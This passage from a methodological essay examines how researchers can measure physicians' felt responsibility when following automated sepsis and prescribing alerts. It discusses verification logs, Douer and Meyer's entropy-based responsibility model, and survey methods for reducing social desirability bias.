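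Students often followed wrong advice even after opening the information they needed to reject it. Among those who opened the reference for the wrongly flagged medicine, 46% still left the medicine out, compared with 83% of those who did not open the reference. In the larger spacecraft experiment, 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted its one false diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A study that measured responsibility by completed checks would have given those 11 students the highest score.

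Students who checked the readings but accepted the aid's false diagnosis may have noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, or they may have looked at the numbers without taking them in. Manzey and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, as we would expect if they had noticed a number that did not fit. Students who accepted it spent no longer than they had when the diagnosis was correct. So researchers should record how long people spend on each source as well as whether they open it. They could also ask people right after the decision what the reading had shown.

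### Other reasons to check

Professionals can check advice more for reasons other than feeling more responsible. Suppose Dr. Brandt opens twice as many test results as Dr. Moyle before acting on an alert. She may expect a lawsuit and want a record of her diligence, which would be reasonable, since mock jurors were easier on a radiologist who had read a scan twice. She may also distrust the software. Or Dr. Moyle may have seen so many patients with sepsis that he needs only two results where she needs four.

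Distrust alone can make a large difference to how much people check. In the first spacecraft experiment, students who had seen the aid miss faults in training made 19.1 clicks a minute to inspect the system while no alarm was on, compared with 14.4 for students who had only heard that the aid might fail. Seeing the misses gave them a better reason to doubt the aid, but no more reason to feel responsible for the spacecraft.

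How completely people check advice also depends on the difficulty and effort involved. Manzey and colleagues found that students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis required two readings, 93.1% when it required three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system to be sure. The hardest cases got the least complete checking, though they may be the ones where a mistake is most likely. People also monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A physician with six patients waiting may open fewer results than she did an hour earlier without feeling any less responsible.

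Knowledge is the hardest of these factors to separate from responsibility in a study of professionals. Lyell and colleagues used students partly because they would all have similar knowledge of prescribing. An experienced physician may already know a drug's dangers and never open the reference, so the log would look the same as a careless student's.

An expert who feels fully responsible may also be right to check less. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always reveals whether the advice is correct. Checking all 40 sepsis alerts takes two hours and catches 24 false alarms, or one every five minutes. Checking the 160 patients without an alert takes eight hours and finds the 4 with sepsis, or one every two hours. If a new version of the software gave wrong advice about only one patient in 500, finding that mistake would take 25 hours, which the physician would have to take from other patients.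 She might sensibly check every alert from the old software, look again at the sickest of the patients without one, and rarely check the new software. How much she should check also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An expert list of necessary checks doesn't help her decide this, because it covers what a check requires and not whether the check is worth making.

### The same physician with and without the alert

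A researcher can rule out some of these explanations by comparing how each physician handles cases with and without an alert. The researcher writes 12 pairs of sepsis cases. The two patients in each pair have similar symptoms and are equally hard to diagnose. For each physician, a computer randomly picks one case from every pair to show with an alert, then shuffles all 24 cases. In each case, the physician can click buttons to see five more pieces of information, three of which a panel of specialists has agreed a physician needs.

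The researcher also varies the cost of checking. In half of the pairs, the information opens at once. In the other half, it takes 20 seconds to load, as it might on a slow hospital network. This gives six cases of each kind, with 18 necessary checks. Here are the numbers of checks that three invented physicians complete:

| Physician | Fast, no alert | Fast, alert | Slow, no alert | Slow, alert |
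|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Nair | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Dr. Weiss | 17 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| Dr. Soto | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

If the researcher had recorded only slow cases with an alert, Dr. Weiss and Dr. Soto would have looked the same, with 5 checks each. The other columns show that Dr. Soto checks little with or without an alert, perhaps because he is very experienced, in a hurry or careless. Dr. Weiss checks thoroughly without an alert, but the alert reduces her checks by 6 in fast cases and by 10 in slow ones. Her knowledge, her general habits and the difficulty of the cases cannot explain this drop, because they are the same with and without the alert. The alert changes Dr. Nair's and Dr. Soto's counts by at most one check, which could easily be chance.

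The comparison shows that Dr. Weiss checks less because of the alert, but it doesn't show that she feels less responsible. The alert is evidence about the patient, so she learns less from each further check, and it makes sense for her to drop the slow ones first. To test this explanation, the researcher could tell her that six in ten alerts are false alarms and run the cases again. If she checked more, she had probably been saving time on advice she believed was accurate. If she still checked little, it would be more plausible that she was leaving the decision to the software, although she might also not have believed the figure. The researcher would still need to ask her whether she felt responsible for the decisions.

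### Rejecting the advice

Some researchers count how often professionals reject advice, which requires only a record of the advice and the final decision. But rejection is a weaker proxy for felt responsibility than checking, because a physician can reject an alert without looking at anything else.

Two physicians could each dismiss 24 of the 40 sepsis alerts, a rejection rate of 60%, without being equally careful. One might check every patient and dismiss exactly the 24 false alarms, while the other checks nobody and dismisses alerts at random, leaving on average about 10 of the 16 patients with sepsis untreated. A researcher can tell them apart by counting rejections of right and wrong advice separately, but the result then depends heavily on diagnostic skill. In the prescribing experiment, medical students overrode the alert and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of cases where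 the alert was correct.

Accepting the advice also doesn't show whether a professional checked it. Rezaeian and colleagues had clinicians rate their agreement with the AI from 1 to 5 and asked them for their own diagnosis only if the rating was below 3. A clinician who answered 5 could have studied the image closely and reached the same conclusion, or glanced at it and deferred to the AI. People who feel less responsible also don't always accept more advice, as Aschauer and colleagues found with managers who could blame an AI.

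Asking physicians for a diagnosis before showing them the advice, as Liu and Wu did, at least shows whether any of them changed their minds. But it also makes every physician think the case through first, so the researcher can't tell whether they would have done so if the advice had come at the start.

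## Calculating how much of a decision was the professional's own

With only a record of alerts and final decisions, a researcher can calculate a rejection rate and also estimate causal responsibility, as Douer and Meyer (2018) do in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. A physician's share of the responsibility ranges from zero, if someone who saw only the alerts could predict all her decisions, to one, if the alerts are no help in predicting them.

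Douer and Meyer call the score measured responsibility when it is calculated from what people actually did. Theoretical responsibility is the score a perfectly rational person would get if she knew exactly how accurate she and the system were.

### Entropy and the formula

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a physician treats half of her patients, a stranger can predict her next decision no better than a coin toss, so her choices have an entropy of 1 bit. If she treats nine in ten, the guess "she will treat" is usually right, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits. For a yes-or-no choice in which p is the probability of a yes, the formula is

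H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p).

With X for the person's choice and Y for the system's advice, measured responsibility is

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X).

H(X) is the entropy of the choices alone. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the entropy that remains once the advice is known. To find it, the researcher calculates the entropy separately for cases with and without an alert, then averages the two, weighting each by how often that kind of case occurs.

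Suppose a physician sees 100 patients, and the sepsis alert appears for 50 of them. She treats 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others. She treats half of her patients overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. She treats 90% of the patients with an alert, which gives an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47 bits. She treats 10% of those without one, which also gives 0.47. The conditional entropy is therefore 0.47, and so is her measured responsibility. A colleague who treats 35 patients with an alert and 15 without one has a measured responsibility of 0.88.

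These scores are not percentages of decisions. The first physician went against the alert in only 10 of 100 cases, and her colleague in 30. The score also rises steeply with the first few departures from the advice. In 50 cases, half with an alert, a physician who dismisses one alert and otherwise follows the advice scores 0.12 instead of 0, even if she dismissed it by accident.

The formula is misprinted in two papers. The conditional entropy equals the joint entropy of choice and advice minus the entropy of the advice, H(X,Y) − H(Y), as given correctly in the 2018 paper. In their report on the experiments described below, Douer and Meyer subtract H(X) instead. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, a later study by Douer and Meyer (2022), contains the same error in its published version. The error makes no difference in the example above,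 where both entropies are 1 bit, but it does for a physician who sees the department's usual 200 patients, 40 of them with an alert, and treats 10 of those 40 and nobody else. Her share is 0.57 by the correct formula and 2.09 by the misprinted one, which is impossible because a share cannot be larger than 1.

### Sorting rectangles with a red or green light

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality-control workers in a factory. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be taller than intact ones, but the heights overlapped. A light showed the system's classification, red for defective and green for intact, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Four in ten items were defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

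For half of the students, the heights overlapped so much that the best strategy by eye alone would have been right about 69% of the time. For the other half, it would have been right about 87% of the time. Every student sorted 100 items with each of two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

| Student's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Theoretical responsibility | Measured responsibility | Rating of own contribution (1–7) |
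|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Measured responsibility fell when the system was better and rose when the student was better, as the model predicts. The largest gap is in the second row, where the less accurate students should have left nearly everything to the accurate system but kept relying on what they saw themselves. Their extra responsibility made their decisions worse than if they had copied the light.

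The ratings in the last column average students' responses to three statements, two of them reverse-scored. The statements covered whether students had used the system's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own abilities, and whether they could have done as well without the system. Cronbach's alpha was 0.87. Douer and Meyer call this average "subjective responsibility", but all three statements are about reliance. A student could say that she had mostly followed the system's indications and still feel accountable for the decisions. The ratings are best read as students' estimates of their own causal contribution.

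Only one statement in the questionnaire used the word "responsible": "When aided by this system, a human remains responsible for the classification process." For the accurate system, the less accurate students rated this statement 4.3 and their own contribution 2.5. Douer and Meyer treat the statement as a rating of another person's responsibility. After rescaling both sets of answers, they conclude that students judged others much as they judged themselves. But the statement differs from the other three in both its subject matter and the person it describes, so the comparison shows little about the effect of either difference.

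### A more cautious system

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the harder version of the task with two systems that were equally good at distinguishing defective from intact items. One was the accurate system from the first experiment. The other was set to miss almost no defective items. It showed red for 99.6% of them but also for 65% of intact items, so a red light was right only about half the time.

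The model predicts that people should contribute far more with the cautious system, because a red light leaves them with most of the work. Theoretical responsibility was 73% with the cautious system and 12% with the other. Measured responsibility was 85% and 43%, and students rated their own contribution at 4.2 and 2.3. This is good evidence for the model, since a designer who considered only how well each system could detect defects would have expected no difference. The experiment also reproduced the large gap between theoretical and measured responsibility with the second system (12% and 43%).

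With the task's settings, the correct formula gives the same 73% and the misprinted one gives 48%, so the misprint does not seem to have affected the predictions.

Across the six combinations of students and systems in the two experiments, average measured responsibility correlated at 0.943 with the average ratings. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their own contribution "quite accurately". However, this correlation compares six pairs of averages, not the scores of 90 students, so it cannot show whether a student who contributed more than others in her group also gave a higher rating. Averages can also correlate highly without agreeing closely. Theoretical and measured responsibility correlated at 0.98, although two of the six predictions were more than 30 points too low.

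For the second experiment, the paper also reports that the ratings and the measured values were identical after rescaling. Each set had only two averages, and the usual rescaling methods make two pairs of averages identical whenever both pairs are in the same order.

A further analysis by Douer and Meyer suggests that students judged their contribution largely by how good the system seemed. In the first experiment, measured responsibility mediated only about a third of the effect of the different combinations on the ratings. When the analysis also included students' opinions of the system and of themselves, the opinion of the system accounted for the largest part of the indirect effect.

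### Judging somebody else's share

In the 2022 study, 30 students did the harder task while 30 others sat behind them and watched. Measured responsibility was 81% with the less accurate system and 49% with the accurate one, close to the values in the first experiment. Both students in each pair then rated how much the one doing the task had contributed. Those who had done the task gave themselves 4.5 with the less accurate system and 2.5 with the accurate one. The observers gave them 4.2 and 3.1.

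Douer and Meyer warn that observers such as managers may hold users responsible for bad outcomes when the users had rightly trusted the system. The ratings support only a narrower conclusion, that observers noticed less of a difference between the two systems than users did. Observers rated the other student's contribution higher than that student did with the accurate system, but not with the less accurate one. The statements they rated were also about the whole task, not its bad outcomes.

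The model has been tried in at least one workplace. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied it to an Israeli cheese factory, where an alert tells the operator that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor causes a false alert. If the operator starts the cleaning anyway, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Climbing up to check the container delays production and costs 750 shekels.

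Operators estimated that they could correctly judge from memory, nine times out of ten, whether a container was empty. But 99.975% of the alerts were true. Even if an operator thinks the container still holds milk after an alert, there is a 99.8% chance it is empty. Cleaning it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for going to look. A rational operator would therefore obey every alert, which makes the operator's theoretical responsibility zero. Douer and colleagues did not calculate measured responsibility from the operators' real decisions.

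They then described to five employees an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, and asked how responsible he was. A control room operator assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these ratings anecdotal, but also see in them a tendency to blame people for outcomes the system determined.

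The supervisor's argument was stronger than this suggests. In the story, he had filled that container himself half an hour earlier, and he said the operator should have called him. A full container lasts about four hours, so his knowledge would have been much stronger evidence than an operator's usual guess. Climbing up to look makes sense once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and a call could easily have raised it above that. The calculation includes only cleaning and climbing, not calling. His colleagues may also have been rating something other than causation. As *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* points out, such judgments may reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error.

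### Different physicians with the same score

The invented physicians below each see 100 patients, 50 of them with an alert.

| What the physician does | Treated with an alert | Treated without an alert | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the alert without looking at the patient | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Examines every patient and agrees with the alert each time | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the opposite of what the alert recommends | 0 | 50 | 0 |
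| Examines every patient and corrects ten mistakes | 45 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Rolls a ten-sided die and defies the alert on a 1 | about 45 | about 5 | about 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin for every patient | about 25 | about 25 | about 1 |
| Treats everybody | 50 | 50 | undefined |

The first two physicians both score zero because the formula includes only the advice and the choice. The second would have noticed any mistake in the advice, and logging her verification effort would distinguish her from the first. The third is dangerous, but her choices are as predictable as theirs, so she also scores zero.

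Random disagreement raises the score as much as good judgment does, because the formula doesn't take into account which patients had sepsis. The physician who rolls a die scores the same as the one who corrects ten mistakes, and the physician who flips a coin gets the highest score in the table. For the last physician, both entropies are zero, so the score would be zero divided by zero.

Measured responsibility therefore describes a physician's causal contribution to decisions, not how much care she took or whether she regards the decisions as her own.

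The score also relies on people's behaviour staying the same over time. Suppose a physician ignores the alert for her first 50 patients, treating half of those with an alert and half of those without, and then follows it for the next 50. She would score 1 for the first 50 and 0 for the next 50, but 0.81 for all 100, which would hide that she had stopped contributing. Douer and Meyer recommend repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the score becomes stable.

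### One decision at a time

The score cannot be calculated for one patient's death because entropy describes a pattern of choices. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for single events.

The first compares three estimates of the chance that, say, a patient has sepsis. One uses only the system's information, another only the physician's, and the third combines them. Her share is

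D(combined, system's) / [D(combined, system's) + D(combined, physician's)],

where D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The further the combined estimate is from the system's, the larger the physician's share.

This measure can distinguish the first two physicians in the table. In the emergency department, 20 of 200 patients have sepsis, so a patient's chance of having it is 10% before any alert or examination. An alert raises it to 40%. Suppose a physician's examination would also have raised it to 40% by itself. If the two sources are independent, together they raise it to 80%. This combined estimate is equally far from the alert's estimate and the physician's, so her share is 0.5. A physician who copies the alert without examining the patient adds nothing to the 40%, so her share is 0.

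To use this measure, an investigator must know what the physician saw and how strongly it pointed to sepsis, and must assume that she drew the right conclusion from it. A physician who opened the blood results without taking them in could receive the same 0.5.

The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew. It equals 1 for the action with the best expected result and falls toward 0 for worse ones. In an example by Douer and Meyer, a system classifies an item as defective, but the worker sees such strong evidence against this that the combined chance of a defect is only 8%. She accepts the item, and it turns out to be defective. Her share of the information is 79%, and her decision scores 1 for reasonableness despite the outcome. This helps anyone judging a physician like Dr. Ferrier, who dismissed a warning that turned out to be right.

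The lower scores are less trustworthy because they depend on the units. An action's score is e raised to the power of its expected value minus that of the best action. In the example, rejecting the item was worth 16 points less than accepting it, which gives a score of practically zero. If we divided all the payoffs by ten, the worker's choices would be as good or bad as before, but rejecting would score 0.20 (e to the power of −1.6). A hospital has no natural unit for weighing a missed case of sepsis against unnecessary fluids, so it could make a poor decision look more or less reasonable by changing the unit.

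### A measure of meaningful involvement

Douer and Meyer developed the model partly in response to rules that require a human in the loop. American and British policies require human judgment or control over weapons, and European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation can appear to comply by employing somebody to approve whatever the system recommends. Douer and Meyer describe a weapons operator who sits in a closed room and presses a button whenever a light comes on. His measured responsibility is zero, even though he authorises every shot.

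Douer and Meyer argue for the measure on the premise that human control is meaningful only if the human has some causal responsibility for the outcome. Designers can also calculate theoretical responsibility before anybody uses the system. In Douer and Meyer's weapons example, the operator's share of responsibility drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at distinguishing targets from other objects and both have the same priorities.

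Their argument is a good reason to investigate jobs with very low scores, but a low score does not prove that the human is unnecessary. A physician might see 1,000 patients, half of them with an alert, and follow the advice for all but one. If that exception saves a life, her involvement may have been worthwhile, yet she scores only 0.01. The formula does not account for how much is at stake in each case.

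A high score is even weaker evidence of meaningful control, as the physician with the coin shows. A hospital that required a score of at least 0.3 would give its physicians a reason to defy the alert at random in about 5 of every 100 cases. Douer and Meyer suggest showing operators their scores to help them judge their own contribution. They also warn that people who feel they contribute little may interfere more than necessary, and seeing a low score could encourage this. It would be safer to show physicians how many of the system's mistakes they corrected and how often they overruled it when it was right.

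## Reducing answers that merely sound responsible

To learn whether a physician regards a decision as her own, a researcher still has to ask her, but every physician knows the expected answer. Medical training, professional codes and the law all make treatment her decision. She may agree that "this decision was mine to answer for" because she has learned the rule, regardless of how she felt when she made the decision.

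Answers that merely sound responsible are a case of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The bias is probably worse for felt responsibility than for most feelings, because professional codes require physicians to take responsibility but not to enjoy their work or trust their software. It may also help explain why clinicians' responsibility ratings cluster at the top of the scale.

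### Responsible but relieved

For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 German physicians training as general practitioners who used large language models such as ChatGPT. Eleven said that responsibility stays with the doctor and cannot pass to the AI. One of them added that deciding is "also our job", which describes the doctor's role rather than a feeling of responsibility.

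Yet trainees also described relief. The AI's outside perspective could make a decision feel easier even though their professional responsibility had not changed. Seven raised the concern that AI support could make doctors feel less responsible or leave decisions to the machine. Five of them were also among the eleven who said responsibility stays with the doctor. A survey with only the direct question would have recorded these five as fully responsible and missed their concern.

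The one trainee whom Dreher and colleagues quote on feeling less responsible was speculating about doctors in general, so the interviews do not show that seven trainees felt less responsible themselves. The interviewer was also a general practice trainee, and some participants knew members of the research team. This may have made it easier for trainees to admit relief, or harder to admit relying on ChatGPT. Dreher and colleagues name social desirability as a limitation, particularly for what trainees disclosed about their use of AI.

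A researcher can look for the same contrast in a questionnaire by adding statements that no professional code covers:

- Relief: "When the alert agreed with me, I was relieved that I was not deciding alone."
- Worry: "If this patient got worse overnight, I would lie awake over it."
- Sharing the burden: "If the software and I both turned out to be wrong, it would weigh on me less than if I had been wrong alone."

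Suppose the average rating of the direct statement is 6.6 out of 7 among physicians who decide without software and 6.5 among those who receive an alert. For the worry statement, the averages are 5.9 and 4.7. Only the ratings of the worry statement suggest that the alert makes a difference.

But a physician may worry less because she is more confident in the diagnosis. Eleven of the German trainees said that AI reduced their uncertainty, and someone can be relieved to feel surer while still feeling fully responsible. The statement about sharing the burden avoids this problem because it assumes that the physician was wrong. She might still agree with it because she expects less blame, so the researcher could add "even if nobody ever found out" to the statement.

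### Three physicians who answer 7

*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviews 121 experiments on reducing social desirability bias. It distinguishes impression management, which is knowingly giving a false answer, from self-deception, which is believing one's own inaccurate answer. People may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and try to help confirm it.

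Three hypothetical physicians each accept a sepsis alert without much thought, and each later rates her felt responsibility a 7. Dr. Haas knows she left the decision to the software, but thinks her head of department might see the results. Dr. Okoye sincerely remembers weighing the decision, because she thinks of herself as a careful physician. Dr. Pereira does not clearly remember how she felt, but she has noticed that half of the questions are about responsibility and assumes the researcher wants high ratings.

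A promise of anonymity might change Dr. Haas's answer, but Dr. Okoye would give the same answer anonymously. Asking her within minutes of the decision would help more, before she has had time to remember it more favorably. For Dr. Pereira, the researcher can mix the items with questions about other aspects of the work and give the study a dull title. The name on the invitation also matters. Zaal and colleagues note that people may lean toward what they think a survey's sponsor would prefer, and a physician could reasonably guess what the software's manufacturer would prefer.

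### Anonymity and neutral words

Responses have to be anonymous to the employer too. In a department of nine physicians, answers to questions about age, sex and seniority will identify most of them, even if the cover letter promises anonymity. The researcher can leave out such questions or report only on groups large enough to hide individuals.

With full anonymity, the researcher can no longer link a physician's answers to the log of what she checked. An outside institute could hold the key that links the two, but then physicians must trust the institute. Zaal and colleagues point out that participants in online surveys often assume they are already anonymous, so extra promises of anonymity may achieve little there.

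Wording can matter far more. In *Self-Reported Rationing Behavior Among US Physicians*, Sheeler, Mundell and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned physicians to one of three statements beginning "It is my responsibility to" in a postal survey, which 2,541 of them returned. 88% agreed when the statement mentioned wise stewardship of financial resources, 81% when it mentioned promoting cost consciousness, and 22% when it used the word "ration".

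Sheeler and colleagues ran this experiment to test for social desirability bias around the word "ration", but the statements also differ in meaning. A physician can sincerely accept a duty to avoid waste and reject a duty to withhold useful care, so the gap of 66 percentage points between the first and last versions does not measure bias alone.

Elsewhere, the survey described rationing without using the word. It asked how often physicians had refrained from using services such as scans or prescription drugs because of the cost to the health system, even when these would have been best for the patient. Of the physicians, 53.1% reported doing so at least once in the past six months. Describing an act plainly can evidently bring out admissions that a loaded word might have discouraged.

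In a study of sepsis alerts, a researcher can ask "Whose decision did this feel like?" and avoid words such as "duty", "blame" and "abdicate". The researcher can also add a preamble that makes either answer acceptable: "Some physicians feel that a decision is entirely theirs when they follow an alert. Others feel that they share it with the software." The second sentence may suggest the idea of sharing to physicians who had never felt it. Giving the preamble to a random half of the participants would show how much it changes the answers, but not which half answered more truthfully.

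Some attempts to soften a question would produce more answers that merely sound responsible. *East Meets West*, a study of a questionnaire on medical professionalism in China, describes asking physicians how often they do something and asking expert reviewers what a physician "should" demonstrate. Asking about frequency suits a study of felt responsibility, but asking what a physician "should" do would prompt respondents to state the professional rule instead of what they feel.

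### Asking about colleagues

Physicians may speak more freely about other people than about themselves. If asked "How responsible do most physicians here feel when they follow the alert?", a physician can describe her own experience without admitting that it is hers.

Asking professionals about their peers might not reveal their own views, because they might simply describe their peers. In *Physicians’ perceptions, reported experience, and perceived structural barriers to shared decision-making*, 542 South Korean physicians rated their own behaviour toward patients, such as involving them in decisions, and that of physicians in general. They rated themselves higher on all four questions, by 0.22 to 0.27 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. This gap could mean that they overrated themselves and that their ratings of others showed how they themselves behave, but it could also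 mean that they rated themselves accurately and underrated others.

The German interviews contain a similar case. Four trainees thought that younger or less experienced doctors were more easily influenced by AI. Three trainees openly admitted that AI had strongly influenced them, so the four remarks about other doctors should not be read as hidden admissions.

Such answers are also partly guesswork, and Zaal and colleagues list limited insight into other people's internal states among the method's drawbacks. The answers are still useful for showing what respondents believe about their colleagues, because a physician who thinks everybody else lets the software decide may find it easier to do the same.

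### Four statements about honesty

Researchers can also measure how prone each participant is to giving flattering answers. The full Marlowe-Crowne scale has 33 statements that sound admirable but are rarely true of anybody, so a person who agrees with many of them is probably trying to look good. *Working Together and Being Physically Active Are Not Enough*, a study of health professionals who treat back pain, counted scores of 20 or more as high.

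Nyilasy and colleagues used four such statements in the first of their bank studies, where people took more responsibility with an AI than with a colleague. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they always tell the truth, always try to be fair, never lose their temper and never cover up their mistakes. Average agreement was almost the same in the two groups (4.88 with the AI and 4.85 with the colleague), and agreement was not significantly related to how much responsibility people took. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that social desirability "does not interfere" with their results.

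Similar average scores on a social desirability scale show only that neither group contained more people who present themselves favorably, and random assignment had already made such a difference unlikely. They don't rule out a pressure that affects everyone equally. If all participants rated their own responsibility 10 points too high because accepting responsibility sounds better, the scale would not detect it.

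Blaming a machine might also look worse than blaming a colleague, so the pressure to sound responsible would differ between the groups. We would then expect the AI to have a larger effect among people with high scores. Instead, the estimated effect shrinks by 4.0 points for each extra point on the scale. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 11 points to an increase of about 3, and the overall effect was only 7 points.

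The statements had a rather low Cronbach's alpha of 0.66. More seriously, someone who does own up to her mistakes will truthfully agree that she never covers them up, so adjusting for her score could remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. The participants also had no professional code to live up to and no employer to impress, so even a perfect result would not show that physicians' answers are free of the bias.

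### A question hidden behind a birthday

Indirect techniques protect participants by ensuring that no one can tell what any one of them has admitted. In randomized response, chance decides which question each participant answers, and only the participant knows which one it was.

In *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement* (2013), Franke, Bagusat and colleagues surveyed surgeons at five conferences. Each surgeon thought of a birthday, such as their mother's. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they said whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they said whether they had ever taken drugs to improve their mental performance without a medical need.

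Of 1,105 surgeons, 328 (29.7%) answered yes. Based on the calendar, an estimated 32.9% got the birthday question and 49.6% of those said yes, which accounts for 16.3 percentage points. The other 13.4 points must come from the 67.1% who got the drug question. Dividing 13.4 by 67.1 shows that about 20% of that group said yes (19.9% using unrounded figures), with a 95% confidence interval of 15.9% to 23.9%.

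When the same anonymous questionnaire asked directly, 8.9% of surgeons admitted to using performance drugs. For antidepressants taken to improve mood, the figures were 15.1% with randomized response and 2.4% with the direct question. Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than half of the surgeons who had used performance drugs, and five in six of those who had used antidepressants, did not report it when asked directly. That would be a very large bias in a profession close to the one in our example.

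A single rate of careless answering could also explain both gaps. If the direct answers were honest, but 27% of the surgeons lost track of the instructions and answered yes or no at random, the first estimate would come out at about 20% and the second at about 15%. That would be a high rate for surgeons, and some of them surely did hide their drug use, but we can't work out how many from the higher figures alone.

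Researchers need to know the truth about each person to settle such questions. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had 6,152 online workers play a dice game in which they could win two dollars by misreporting the result. In one version, the computer recorded every roll, which identified the cheaters. In the other, players predicted the roll in private, so the researchers could only estimate how many had cheated. They then asked all the players about cheating, either directly or with one of three indirect techniques.

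Two of the techniques, including the type that Franke and colleagues used, did not reduce false answers. The third was the crosswise model, in which people say only whether their answers to a sensitive and a harmless question are the same or different. It led more of the cheaters to admit what they had done, but it also made more of the honest players look like cheaters. None of the three outperformed the direct question.

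A worse method can look better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 physicians (10%) feel that the software makes their decisions. When asked directly, 50 of them admit it, so the estimate is 5%. With an indirect technique, 80 admit it, but 90 of the other 900 misunderstand the instructions and give the answer that counts as an admission. The estimate rises to 17%, and the number of wrong answers rises from 50 to 110.

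Physicians have more to lose than online workers hiding a two-dollar lie, so they might benefit more from the protection. They might also follow the instructions more carefully. But neither possibility justifies assuming that the higher estimate is more accurate.

### Counting statements

A list experiment is easier to follow. The researcher randomly divides physicians into two groups and asks how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements:

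- "I worked a night shift last week."
- "I prefer to read guidelines on paper."
- "I have supervised a student this month."
- "I speak more than two languages."

The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one: "When I follow the sepsis alert, the decision no longer feels like mine."

Suppose the first group reports an average of 2.10 statements and the second 2.35. The lists differ only in the sensitive statement, so the extra 0.25 implies that 25% of physicians hold that view.

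The estimate is very imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 200 physicians in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200), or 0.10. The 95% confidence interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 5% to 45%. If the same 400 physicians had answered a direct question and 25% had said yes, the margin of error would have been about 4 percentage points instead of 20. Reducing the list's margin to 5 points would take more than 6,000 physicians.

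The researcher also wants to know whether some physicians conceal their view when asked directly. Suppose 10% of another 400 physicians agree with the sensitive statement in response to a direct question. The list estimate suggests that a further 15% hold the view but won't say so. The interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 35 percentage points, so the apparent concealment could be due to chance alone.

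*Novel approaches to estimating abortion incidence* describes a partial solution, the double list experiment. Every physician answers two different lists. One group sees the sensitive statement only in the first list, and the other group sees it only in the second. Each list yields an estimate, and the researcher averages the two. If answers to the two lists are unrelated, the interval in our example narrows to between 11% and 39%.

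A list can also fail to hide a person's answer. A physician for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals that the sensitive one is true of her, so the researcher should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person. Participants must also count correctly while searching their memories. *Can you repeat the question?* discusses this burden and the mixed evidence on whether lists reduce underreporting. Finally, a list produces estimates only for groups, so it can't show whether the physicians who feel less responsible are the ones who check less.

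In the review by Zaal and colleagues, more than half of the 20 papers on list experiments found a significant reduction in bias. But Zaal and colleagues judged success by whether answers differed between the direct and indirect conditions, a standard that Höglinger and Jann show to be unreliable. None of these techniques can help with Dr. Okoye either, because she believes her own answer and so has nothing to hide.

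For most studies of felt responsibility, a neutral direct question with a few statements about relief and worry is a better choice than a list experiment. Adding a list experiment makes sense when thousands of physicians are available.

### Reasons to deny responsibility

So far the expected answer has been "I am responsible", but a physician facing a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing has reason to deny responsibility. Dr. Ferrier dismissed a correct warning and privately feels that the decision was entirely hers. If a researcher's questionnaire arrives in the same week as a letter from the family's lawyer, she may answer 3 or leave the question blank, because a written 7 could look like a confession.

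The third bank study provides slight evidence of such defensiveness. The more participants felt that their self-worth at work was under threat, the less of the responsibility they took, by 2.1 points out of 100 for each point on a seven-point threat scale. This is a correlation, and participants rated the threat after they had divided the responsibility. A threat to one's self-worth is also very different from a threat to one's licence.

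The two pressures can cancel out in the average. Suppose 100 physicians all feel responsible at a level of 5, but 50 answer 6 to impress their department head and the other 50 answer 4 because they have a complaint pending. The average is still 5, so the survey appears accurate even though every answer is wrong. If anonymity then made everyone honest, the average would not change, and the researcher might conclude that there had been no bias. She should therefore compare physicians with and without a pending complaint, and look at the spread of the answers as well as the average.

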